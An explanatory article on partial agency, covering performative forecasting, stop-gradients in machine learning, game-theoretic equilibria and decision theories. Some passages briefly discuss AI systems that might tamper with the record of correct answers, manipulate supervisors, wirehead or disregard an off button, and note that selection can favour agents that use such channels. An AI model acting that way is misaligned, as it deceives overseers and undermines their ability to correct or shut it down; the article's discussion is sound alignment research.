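# Partial agency: optimizing some variables while treating others as fixed

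## What partial agency means

Partial agency means pursuing a result through some of the channels by which one's choices affect it, while treating other channels as fixed even though they are not. A channel is any route by which a choice, prediction or belief affects that result. Full agency means optimizing through every channel, including other people's knowledge of what one will do. The terms come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended aims, but the pattern is much older, and many instances of it have nothing to do with AI.

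Traffic forecasting can be an example of partial agency. Engineers at a navigation service adjust their model until its predictions match the traffic they measure. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of forecasts that influence their own targets, points out that a forecast of light traffic on a route draws drivers onto it and so tends to make itself false. Engineers who refit the model to last week's measurements treat the traffic as fixed and adjust only the model. They could instead publish whichever forecast produced the most predictable traffic, which might well improve their accuracy figures.

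A small shopkeeper does much the same with prices. The shopkeeper looks up the going price of eggs and decides how many to stock at that price. Every extra box on the shelf adds to the supply and lowers the price very slightly, but the shopkeeper ignores this and loses almost nothing. A merchant who owned half the eggs in the region would lose a lot of money by ignoring it.

Changing one's mind is another everyday example. When a belief conflicts with a fact, a sensible person changes the belief. Sometimes they could change the fact instead. Someone who expects a job interview to go badly can make that expectation accurate by turning up unprepared, but few people would call that a good way to acquire true beliefs.

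In each of these cases, a result f(x, y) depends on two quantities. The agent chooses x, which is the forecast, the order, or the belief. The other quantity, y, looks fixed but depends on x, so that y = g(x) for some function g. A partial agent looks for the x that makes f(x, y) best with y held at its present value, while a full agent looks for the x that makes f(x, g(x)) best. A partial agent may know g. The traffic engineers, for example, may know that drivers respond to forecasts and still never use that knowledge to choose one forecast over another.

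### A worked example

Suppose a town council publishes a forecast x of the queue at the local fuel station, in hundreds of cars. High forecasts worry drivers, who then hurry to fill their tanks, and the queue that actually forms is y = 0.5x + 1. The council wants accurate forecasts and short queues, so it measures its performance by

loss = (x − y)² + y².

A loss is a number that measures how badly things went, so smaller is better. The first term here is the forecasting error and the second is the penalty for the queue.

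A council that holds y fixed has an easy problem. It cannot do anything about y², as it sees matters, so it sets x equal to the last queue it observed. Then the queue changes, and the council does the same again. Starting from a forecast of zero, the process runs like this:

| Round | Forecast x | Loss expected if the queue stays put | Queue y that forms | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
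| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 1.88 | 3.53 |
| Limit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each revision would reduce the council's loss if the queue stayed as the council last saw it. In round 1 the council expects to cut its loss from 2 to 1, but the drivers respond, the queue lengthens, and the loss ends up at 2.5. Each unit of change in the forecast moves the queue by half a unit, so the distance between x and 2 halves every round and x settles at 2. At that point the forecast is exactly right, and a council that treats the queue as fixed has no reason to change its forecast.

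A council that optimizes through both slots substitutes 0.5x + 1 for y before it chooses. The loss then simplifies to 0.5x² + 2, which has its minimum of 2 at x = 0, so the council announces that there will be no queue. A queue of one hundred cars forms anyway. The forecast is wrong, but the queue is half as long as the one the honest procedure ends with.

The two councils' gradients differ. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the controlled quantity changes, and gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts that quantity in the direction that lowers the loss. With y held fixed, the gradient is 2(x − y), which is zero at x = 2. With y free to respond, the gradient is x, which is 2 at that point. The difference comes entirely from the drivers' response. At x = 2, the loss rises by 4 per unit of extra queue, and each unit of forecast adds half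 a unit of queue, which contributes 2 to the gradient. The partial council leaves out this term, so it stops at x = 2, even though a slightly lower forecast would reduce its loss.

In this sense, a partial agent passes up a gain it could have had, but that isn't necessarily foolish. The council at x = 2 has twice the loss but tells the truth, while the council at x = 0 gets its better score by misleading the town. Whether passing up the gain is a defect depends on whether anyone wanted the agent to pursue it.

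### Best responses, fixed points and scoring rules

Game theorists would call each of the partial council's revisions a best response, meaning the best choice given what everyone else is doing. When all the players are at a best response at the same time, the game is at an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the most common version, the Nash equilibrium, as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy given the strategies of the others. If the drivers are the second player and always respond with y = 0.5x + 1, then x = 2 and y = 2 is the equilibrium. The words "given the strategies of the others" contain the partial agent's assumption, because they hold the other players' strategies fixed and so exclude anything a player could gain by influencing them.

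The point x = 2 is also a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A prediction is a fixed point when it is still accurate after its own effect on the outcome is counted. There may be several such predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that there is exactly one if the outcome always moves by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of any change in the prediction. The fuel queue meets this condition because its slope is one half.

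Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken the stable point of repeated refitting to an echo chamber. The data collected after the forecast is published agree with it, so they don't show whether another forecast would have produced a smaller loss. The council could find that out only by trying a different forecast or knowing how drivers respond.

The loss in this example includes the length of the queue, so it openly rewards a council for shortening the queue. But forecasters who care only about accuracy face the same split. The explanation depends on proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe. One such rule sets the penalty to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty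 of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

That guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption and show that the report with the best expected score is then generally not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. The squared penalty shows why. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the error and the second is the unpredictability of the event, the same two-part form as the council's loss. A forecaster who can push q towards 0 or 1 can shrink the second term, and may accept some error to do so.

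*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) describes a game in which one player picks a prediction to score well against a given belief about the world, and the other sets that belief to whatever the prediction would bring about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score), the equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points. If the predictor moves first and anticipates the adjustment, it instead makes the report that scores best, which may not be honest.

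### Where the term comes from

The name dates from Abram Demski's post *Partial Agency* (2019), in which he noted that three alignment researchers were using different words for what looked like one thing. Evan Hubinger called it "myopia", Scott Garrabrant called it "stop-gradients", and Demski had been calling it "directionality". Demski describes the post's contents as very rough intuitions. His sequence page (2019), which collects the post with five follow-ups, presents the series as an attempt to take the concept of agency apart.

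In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) had described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question and gives no weight to long-term consequences. He suggested building such an agent with a stop-gradient, and credited Garrabrant with the analogy. A stop-gradient passes a value through unchanged but makes the learning algorithm treat it as a constant. With a stop-gradient on y in the fuel example, gradient descent will move toward x = 2.

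Demski found the same structure in Nash equilibrium. A player's strategy affects the payoff directly, through the actions it produces, and indirectly, because other players know the strategy and adjust to it. The equilibrium condition maximizes the payoff only through the direct effect. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver known for going straight more often than in equilibrium can induce opponents to swerve. A player trained over many rounds to do its best within each round loses this advantage, which is why "myopia" also seemed an apt term. The term "directionality" came from the case of belief, where one adjusts the map to fit the territory without changing the territory.

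The three labels differ slightly in meaning. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai observed that a system that does not optimize for future questions might still tamper with the record of the correct answer to the present one. Such a system would be myopic without being one-directional. Demski agreed and suggested that myopia may be the weaker condition. Later attempts at exact definitions had to account for this difference.

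Demski also counts steep time discounting and updating on evidence as partial agency. An agent that cares little about later rewards ignores how its present choices affect them, and a more patient trader can exploit this repeatedly. The problem with updating shows up in a bet. For example, someone might offer to pay you £100 if a coin lands tails, but only if they correctly predict that you would have handed over £1 had it landed heads. Once you have seen heads, paying the £1 looks pointless, but people who reason that way never receive the £100. An "updateless" agent, which keeps to the policy that looked best before the coin landed, does better on average because it considers how its policy affects the prediction, which the updating agent ignores.

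Decision theory provides another example. An agent using causal decision theory counts only what its act would cause, while one using evidential decision theory also counts what the act would be evidence for, and so admits more channels. Two more examples come from AI safety. An agent that avoids wireheading satisfies its preferences by changing the world, rather than by altering the preferences or the signal that records their satisfaction. An agent that respects an off button, or declines to manipulate its supervisors, likewise doesn't use a channel that could have helped it achieve its goals. In the comments, Demski added natural selection, which favours a gene that outcompetes its rivals in the current population even if its spread leaves the whole population worse off.

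Partial agency may not be a single phenomenon, and Demski himself called the concept "probably confused". It seemed odd to call an agent partial for refusing to wirehead, and a myopic agent might simply have an unusual time preference. In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah thought the case of belief had a simpler explanation: people want accurate beliefs as a means to other ends, so they aren't trying to minimize the gap between belief and fact in every available way. Demski agreed that accuracy is usually a means, but answered that we still need to explain why beliefs are adjusted to fit the facts and not the reverse, particularly in machine learning, where the training objective is accurate prediction alone.

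Specifying which result an agent is partial with respect to clears up much of the confusion. An agent that takes the largest reward available today is a full optimizer of today's reward and a partial optimizer of the lifetime total. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world loses nothing with respect to that goal when it declines to rewrite it. It is partial only with respect to some internal satisfaction signal, which it may never have been trying to maximize. By contrast, an agent that treats its off button as fixed does give up some of what it is otherwise pursuing. The idea of partial agency is still in use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for example, proposes a forecasting system whose training never depends on what its deployed forecasts bring about.

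Demski was most interested in why partial agency is so widespread in nature. He had long assumed that agents would tend toward full agency in the long run, because an agent that uses an extra channel can usually get more of what it wants, and that this pressure would defeat attempts to engineer partial agents. Yet partial agency seems to be exactly what one wants for belief, and even a full agent would apparently need it as a component, because planning through every channel requires an accurate map of them.

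It is hard to explain why partial agency persists. A process that selects agents by their results, such as evolution, a market or a training algorithm, ought to favour whichever agent gets the best results, by whatever channel. If the process cannot detect a channel, it cannot penalize agents for using it. Suppose the town's voters always kept the council with the lowest recorded loss. The council at x = 2 forecasts accurately and has a loss of 4, but it would be voted out as soon as a rival worked out that announcing no queue reduces the loss to 2. Demski tentatively answered that most learning processes do not select agents this way, because they credit each answer with its own score and not with the help it gives to later answers.

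## Stop-gradients and alternating optimization in machine learning

Programmers often deliberately make neural networks partial optimizers by adding a stop-gradient during training. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the command for this is "detach". Each round of training has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter (each adjustable number in the network). *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a stop-gradient as an operation that returns its input in the forward pass and a gradient of zero in the backward pass.

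A stop-gradient returns its input but is treated as having a derivative of zero. No ordinary function does both, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1 everywhere. Treutlein and Hudson therefore call the stop-gradient a notational convention. Shen and colleagues make it precise by labeling each appearance of a parameter w in the loss as either live (w₁) or frozen (w₂). They differentiate with respect to w₁ alone, then set both equal to w.

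At w = 3, the loss w × w has a value of 9 and a gradient of 2w, or 6. With a stop-gradient on the second factor, the value is still 9 but the gradient is w, or 3. Here the stop-gradient only slows training, but it can also reverse the direction of an update, as in *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), which deals with search systems for legal documents. The loss contains the term −(r − s) × s, where s is a document's score and r is its target. The factor (r − s) is meant to reduce the upward push as the score nears the target. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the full derivative is 2s − r = 0.2, so gradient descent lowers a score that is already too low, because a lower score makes (r − s) larger. With that factor frozen, the derivative is −0.3 and the score rises.

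The drawback is that theorems about the loss are no longer enough to predict what training will do. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on models that score reasoning steps, points out that its stop-gradient changes the updates but not the loss or its minimizers, so training may never reach a minimizer.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has relied on frozen targets for decades. Many of its methods estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward expected from that state onward, discounted by a factor γ per step. Waiting to observe the whole total would be slow, so temporal-difference learning revises the estimate after one step, using the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value.

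Similarly, suppose a commuter expects a 30-minute drive, and after 10 minutes she reaches a bridge from which the rest usually takes 25. She should raise her estimate for the whole trip to 35 minutes. Lowering her estimate for the rest of the drive to 20 minutes would also make the two estimates agree, but she has learned nothing new about that stretch of road.

The temporal-difference error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s is the present state, s′ is the next one and r is the reward between them. The update adds αδ∇V(s) to the parameters, where α is a small step size and ∇V(s) is the gradient of the earlier estimate. The same network produces V(s) and V(s′), but the update does not differentiate through V(s′), as *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) points out, so researchers call it a semi-gradient. Leemon Baird proposed the alternative, the residual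 gradient, in 1995. It reduces δ² by adjusting both estimates. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) says this method is guaranteed to converge, though potentially slowly.

Adjusting both estimates can produce wrong values when the next state is random. In a textbook example, state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always gives a reward of 1, and C always gives 0. Without discounting, the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With these values, the squared errors along a path add up to 0.25, because A's estimate always differs from the next one by ½. Changing B's value to ¾ and C's to ¼ reduces the total to 0.125. Residual-gradient training on single observed transitions settles on these wrong values, which are easier to predict from A. Semi-gradient training finds the true values, because only B's own reward moves B's estimate. Drawing two independent next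 states from each state fixes the residual method, but an agent acting in the world usually gets only one.

Semi-gradients can fail too. Suppose a single parameter w sets the estimated value of one state to w and of the next to 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. Training uses only the step from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, and a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 1.08 at every update. Each update moves the target, 1.8w, further than it moves the estimate, w, so the error increases and w grows without limit. The residual gradient would shrink w towards zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the classic counterexamples of this kind to Baird and to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997).

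Practitioners mostly use semi-gradients. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the standard algorithms DQN, SAC and PPO among the methods that rely on them. It also notes that "gradient TD" methods, which follow the full gradient of a related objective, have stronger convergence guarantees. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that semi-gradient methods converge less robustly but generally perform well in applications.

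DQN, or deep Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state and holds its targets fixed for longer. A second copy of the network, the target network, computes the targets, and the algorithm updates this copy only at intervals. Between updates, training is ordinary regression towards fixed numbers. This steadies learning, but w still diverges in the example above. While the target network is frozen, w settles at 1.8 times its old value. The algorithm then updates the copy, and the next round multiplies w by 1.8 again.

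Settai and colleagues prove a condition under which very wide two-layer networks trained with added noise converge despite a moving target. At any moment there is a best fit to the current target, and the target shifts as the network approaches that fit. If the network approaches the fit fast enough to outweigh the target's movement, training converges to a unique fixed point. The fuel-queue forecast settled for a similar reason, since each change in the forecast moved the queue by only half as much. The noise and regularization that stabilize training also bias the final estimates, and Settai and colleagues bound this bias.

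### Networks that learn from their own outputs

Stop-gradients matter even more in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from data without human labels. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method that uses two distorted copies of the same photograph. An encoder network turns each copy into a list of numbers. A small predictor network then uses one copy's list to guess the other's. The loss falls as the guess becomes more similar to the other copy's list.

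An encoder that gives the same list for every photograph gets a perfect score but is useless, a failure researchers call collapse. SimSiam puts a stop-gradient on the target, so training fits the prediction to the target without also fitting the target to the prediction. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced the earlier method BYOL, also treats the target as fixed, but takes it from a second encoder whose parameters are a slow moving average of the first one's.

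Both papers report experiments that removed parts of their methods to see which parts mattered. The encoder was then frozen, and a simple classifier was trained on its outputs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

| Method | Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Stop-gradient but no predictor | 0.1% |
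| BYOL | Moving-average target | 72.5% |
| BYOL | Target from a fixed random network | 18.8% |
| BYOL | Target from the current network, with stop-gradient | 0.3% |

SimSiam was trained for 100 passes through the data and BYOL for 300, so the table can't be used to rank the two methods. Without the stop-gradient, SimSiam's loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and its outputs became constant. The stop-gradient alone does not prevent this. When SimSiam has no predictor and each copy takes a turn as the target, the two partial gradients add up to half of the full gradient, so freezing the target changes only the speed of training.

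The version of BYOL in the last row of the table kept its stop-gradient and lost only the moving average. BYOL can still reach 66.5% without the moving average if its predictor is made to learn faster, which suggests that the predictor has to keep up with the encoder.

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam works by alternating optimization. In the procedure they described, each photograph has a stored target. One step improves the encoder with the targets fixed, and the next resets each target to the encoder's average output for that photograph. To test this idea, they kept targets fixed for 10 or 100 training steps and got slightly better results than with SimSiam. When they stored a running average of each photograph's targets, the method reached 55.0% accuracy without a predictor.

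They acknowledged that this does not explain why training avoids collapse. Both steps reduce the same loss, and a constant encoder with constant targets would reduce it to zero. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes that part of the gradient pushes outputs away from their common average. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) argues that sending gradients through only one branch prevents training from shrinking all the distances between outputs at once.

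*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear networks, training without a stop-gradient or moving average always collapses. With either one, useful solutions can exist and are generally stable, but training does not always find them. In 10,000 simulated runs with one-dimensional inputs, 82.0% of those with a stop-gradient and 92.8% of those with a moving average reached a useful solution, and the rest collapsed. Neither method converged in a larger experiment on video, where classification accuracy with a stop-gradient rose at first but fell late in training.

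### Two networks and no common loss

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks with opposing objectives. A generator produces images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Programmers typically alternate between improving the discriminator with the generator fixed and improving the generator with the discriminator fixed. *Bootstrap your own latent* notes that the two networks don't jointly minimize any loss, and conjectures that the same is true of the two networks in BYOL, the method it introduces.

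In a simple example, one player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while another controls y and tries to make the product large. Each treats the other's number as fixed, so x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x. Starting from (1, 0), the pair (x, y) moves in a circle through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0).

No loss can have these updates as its downhill direction, because it would have to fall all the way round the circle and still have the same value at the end as at the start. This can be checked more quickly with derivatives. If such a loss L existed, its derivative with respect to x would be y, and its derivative with respect to y would be −x. Differentiating the first with respect to y gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to x gives −1, but for a smooth function these must be equal.

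Ponce and colleagues applied the same test to networks trained with a squared-error loss. They proved that, in general, neither stop-gradient nor moving-average training follows the gradient of any smooth function, which confirmed the conjecture about BYOL.

The xy game has one equilibrium, (0, 0), which minimizes neither xy nor −xy. Similarly, stop-gradient training can stop only where the live part cannot be improved given the frozen part. In Ponce and colleagues' analysis, the predictor at such a point is the best one for the encoder, but the pair generally does not minimize the original loss. Shen and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning stops when the value estimates equal the targets computed from them.

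Training may never reach equilibrium. If both players in the xy game update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the square of their distance from (0, 0) grows by 1% each round, and they spiral outwards. If they take turns, they keep circling (0, 0). Neither pattern can occur when the parts share a single loss and each step reduces it, as in Chen and He's stored-target scheme.

### Restoring the gradient

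The players could avoid the spiral by anticipating each other. Luke Metz and colleagues did this in "unrolled" GANs by differentiating through several of the opponent's future updates. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that unrolling stabilizes training and introduces a related method, LOLA, for reinforcement learning.

A "naive" learner changes its own parameters θ₁ to improve its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. The learner can influence that step because it depends on θ₁.

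In the xy game, with both the step and the look-ahead set to 0.1, the first player expects y to increase by 0.1x. LOLA therefore changes the gradient for x from y to y + 0.1x, and changes the second player's update in the same way. The squared distance from (0, 0) now shrinks by about 1% each round, so the players spiral inwards. The first player expects to face x(y + 0.1x), whose full derivative with respect to x is y + 0.2x. LOLA gives only y + 0.1x because it still holds fixed one of the two occurrences of x in the extra term, 0.1x · x.

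Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. The LOLA learners' behaviour matched it 81.0% of the time, against 20.8% for the naive learners. The naive learners took into account how the opponent's current strategy would respond to their moves, but ignored that the opponent would keep learning.

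Using the extra channel also helped when only one player did it. Against a naive learner, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28, while another naive learner averaged −1.99. But a player must know how its opponent learns in order to steer it. In a more complex game, two players collect coloured coins and cooperate by picking up only their own colour. LOLA learners did so about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

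LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It also says that LOLA can push players away from stable points where they should stay. *COLA* tries to make the players' assumptions about each other consistent. Another successor, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable form of look-ahead, according to *LOQA* (2024).

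### When stopping a gradient helps

Recent work on image generation compares partial and full gradients. A flow map is a model that turns random noise into an image in one or a few large steps, where earlier models needed many small ones. Its training targets depend partly on its own outputs. Shen and colleagues prove that for one flow-map method, MeanFlow, the correct flow map is the only stationary point of training with the stop-gradient, and that it is no longer a stationary point if the stop-gradient is removed.

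The reason is much the same as for states A, B and C, and for the forecaster who can influence an event. Following the full gradient makes the target less variable but introduces some error. Shen and colleagues also show that MeanFlow's updates are not the gradient of any smooth loss but still converge to the correct map. Their proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity trained in continuous time.

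The position of the stop-gradient also matters. Shen and colleagues trained two other kinds of flow map, Eulerian and Lagrangian, on small photographs. They compared full gradients, an earlier placement of the stop-gradient, and their own "slim" placement, which freezes more terms. The scores below measure how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Flow map | Stop-gradient | Score, 1 step | Score, 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
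|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian | None | 34.3 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian | Earlier placement | 122.0 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| Eulerian | Slim | 25.4 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Lagrangian | None | 291.9 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian | Earlier placement | 25.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian | Slim | 47.6 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

The earlier placement made one-step Eulerian images far worse than no stop-gradient did, but it greatly improved the one-step Lagrangian ones. Both stop-gradient versions used about half the memory of full gradients, which is a practical reason to stop a gradient even when the full one would work.

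Programmers can also let part of a gradient through. *Modular MeanFlow* (2025) varies the share from none to all. With the full gradient, training oscillated and often diverged. With none, training was smooth, but the model fitted long-range motion poorly. The paper recommends changing the share gradually during training. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a component of language models. A stop-gradient keeps the updates from growing too large at the start of training, but it makes them biased estimates of the true gradient.

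A stop-gradient restricts only the update that contains it, not the choice of learning algorithm. Treutlein and Hudson point out that an engineer who tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one that accumulates the lowest loss will favour algorithms without a stop-gradient when predictions can influence outcomes.

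## Causal interventions and equilibria as rules for what is held fixed

A programmer who adds a stop-gradient decides which quantities an update may treat as variable. Theories of rational choice need a similar rule for what to hold fixed. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella compares a day with it to a day without it, holding the weather fixed. That is easy to justify for the weather, but harder when the rest of the world includes people who have predicted the choice or will react to it.

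### Nash players and Stackelberg leaders

Suppose the drivers in a game of chicken have these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability p, swerving yields 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and going straight yields 4p. These are equal when p is ½. So if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each gets 2 on average.

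Suppose one driver considers going straight 51% of the time. If the other driver's strategy stays fixed at half and half, this gains nothing, because every strategy averages 2 against it. But if the other driver learns of the change, they average 1.98 by swerving and 1.96 by going straight, so they always swerve. The first driver then averages 3.51. A driver known to be committed to always going straight gets 4.

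Game theorists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader. The follower sees the leader's strategy and best-responds to it, so the leader chooses the strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff after that response. In the strong version of this equilibrium, which *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines formally, a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers. In the notation used earlier, a Nash player improves f(x, y) with y fixed, and a leader improves f(x, g(x)), where g is the follower's best response. The leader still treats g as fixed. If both drivers assume the other will respond and commit to going straight, they both get 0.

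Commitment can also help a player when the committed move is never a best response. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Up always gives player 1 one unit more than down, so player 2 expects up and plays left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to down, player 2 does better by playing right, and player 1 gets 2. Committing to play down slightly more than half the time raises player 1's average to nearly 2.5. Announcing "down" without commitment achieves nothing, because player 1 would gain by switching back to up whatever player 2 did. In chicken, a driver's announcement that they will go straight is more believable, because going straight is their best move if the opponent swerves.

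A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, because the leader could always commit to the equilibrium strategy. But in two-player zero-sum games, a player loses nothing by treating the opponent as fixed, because, as Conitzer notes, the best commitment is worth exactly as much as equilibrium play.

The leader's strategy is also part of an equilibrium of a larger game that opens with the commitment. The usual example is a firm that sets its output before its rival does, instead of at the same time as in Cournot competition. A Nash player therefore ignores its strategy's influence on the other players only if they can find out what the strategy is. For example, two strangers who meet once on a road may have no such influence to ignore.

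### Interventions on a causal graph

A follower reacts to a leader because the leader's commitment causes the reaction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general method for working out what an action would cause, using a causal graph in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The operation do(X = x) cuts every arrow into X, sets X to x, and recalculates the variables downstream of X. All other variables keep their earlier probabilities. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation in equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and an intervention replaces the equation for X with a constant.

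The smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised, shows how this differs from ordinary conditional probability. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then:

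P(cancer | smokes) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

P(cancer | do(smokes)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The upper line uses the share of smokers who have the lesion, and the lower line uses the share of the whole population. Learning that someone smokes is evidence that their health is worse, but making them smoke provides no such evidence, because the operation cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking.

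In the fuel-queue example, the forecast affects the queue, so a council that chose its forecast by this method would announce that there will be no queue. The do-operator excludes correlations that the choice does not cause, but it includes all of the choice's causal effects, even unwanted ones.

### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by intervening on it, whereas evidential decision theory conditions on the act, as one would on a piece of news. They disagree most famously in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

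A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works through both calculations. For an evidential agent, the expected winnings are:

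One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A causal agent starts from some probability q that the opaque box is full. The choice has no effect on the sealed box, so q is the same for both options:

One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of q. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that an evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the disagreement arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

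Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third calculation in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor has a model of the agent that computes the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum. If the function's output changes, both the act and the prediction change. A functional agent therefore gets the same figures as an evidential agent, $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box. In the smoking problem, the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, so a functional agent smokes, as a causal agent does.

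*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents all three theories on a single graph by adding a variable for the agent's decision rule. An evidential agent conditions on the act, a causal agent intervenes on the act, and a functional agent intervenes on the rule. The table compares these theories with the two kinds of player in a game.

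| Chooser | What the chooser varies | What changes with it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash player | Own strategy | The outcome of the game | The other players' strategies |
| Stackelberg leader | Own commitment | The follower's move | The follower's way of responding |
| Causal agent | The act | Effects of the act | Everything not downstream of the act |
| Evidential agent | The act, treated as news | Everything correlated with the act | What the agent has already observed |
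| Functional agent | The output of the decision procedure | Acts and predictions that depend on that output, and their effects | Everything else |

### Agents who predict themselves

A causal agent needs a probability that the opaque box is full, and a sensible estimate depends on what the agent expects to do. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed that a choice should be ratifiable, meaning that once you have decided on it and counted that decision as evidence, no alternative looks better. Someone who has decided to one-box should think the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, but taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to two-box expects $11,000 and would expect only $10,000 from one box, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. The test resembles the Nash condition, since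 a ratifiable choice is a best response to the prediction it makes likely.

Sometimes neither option passes. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller learns that Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be, will come for him tomorrow. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he decides to stay, he should expect Death in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better, but if he decides to flee, Damascus looks better for the same reason.

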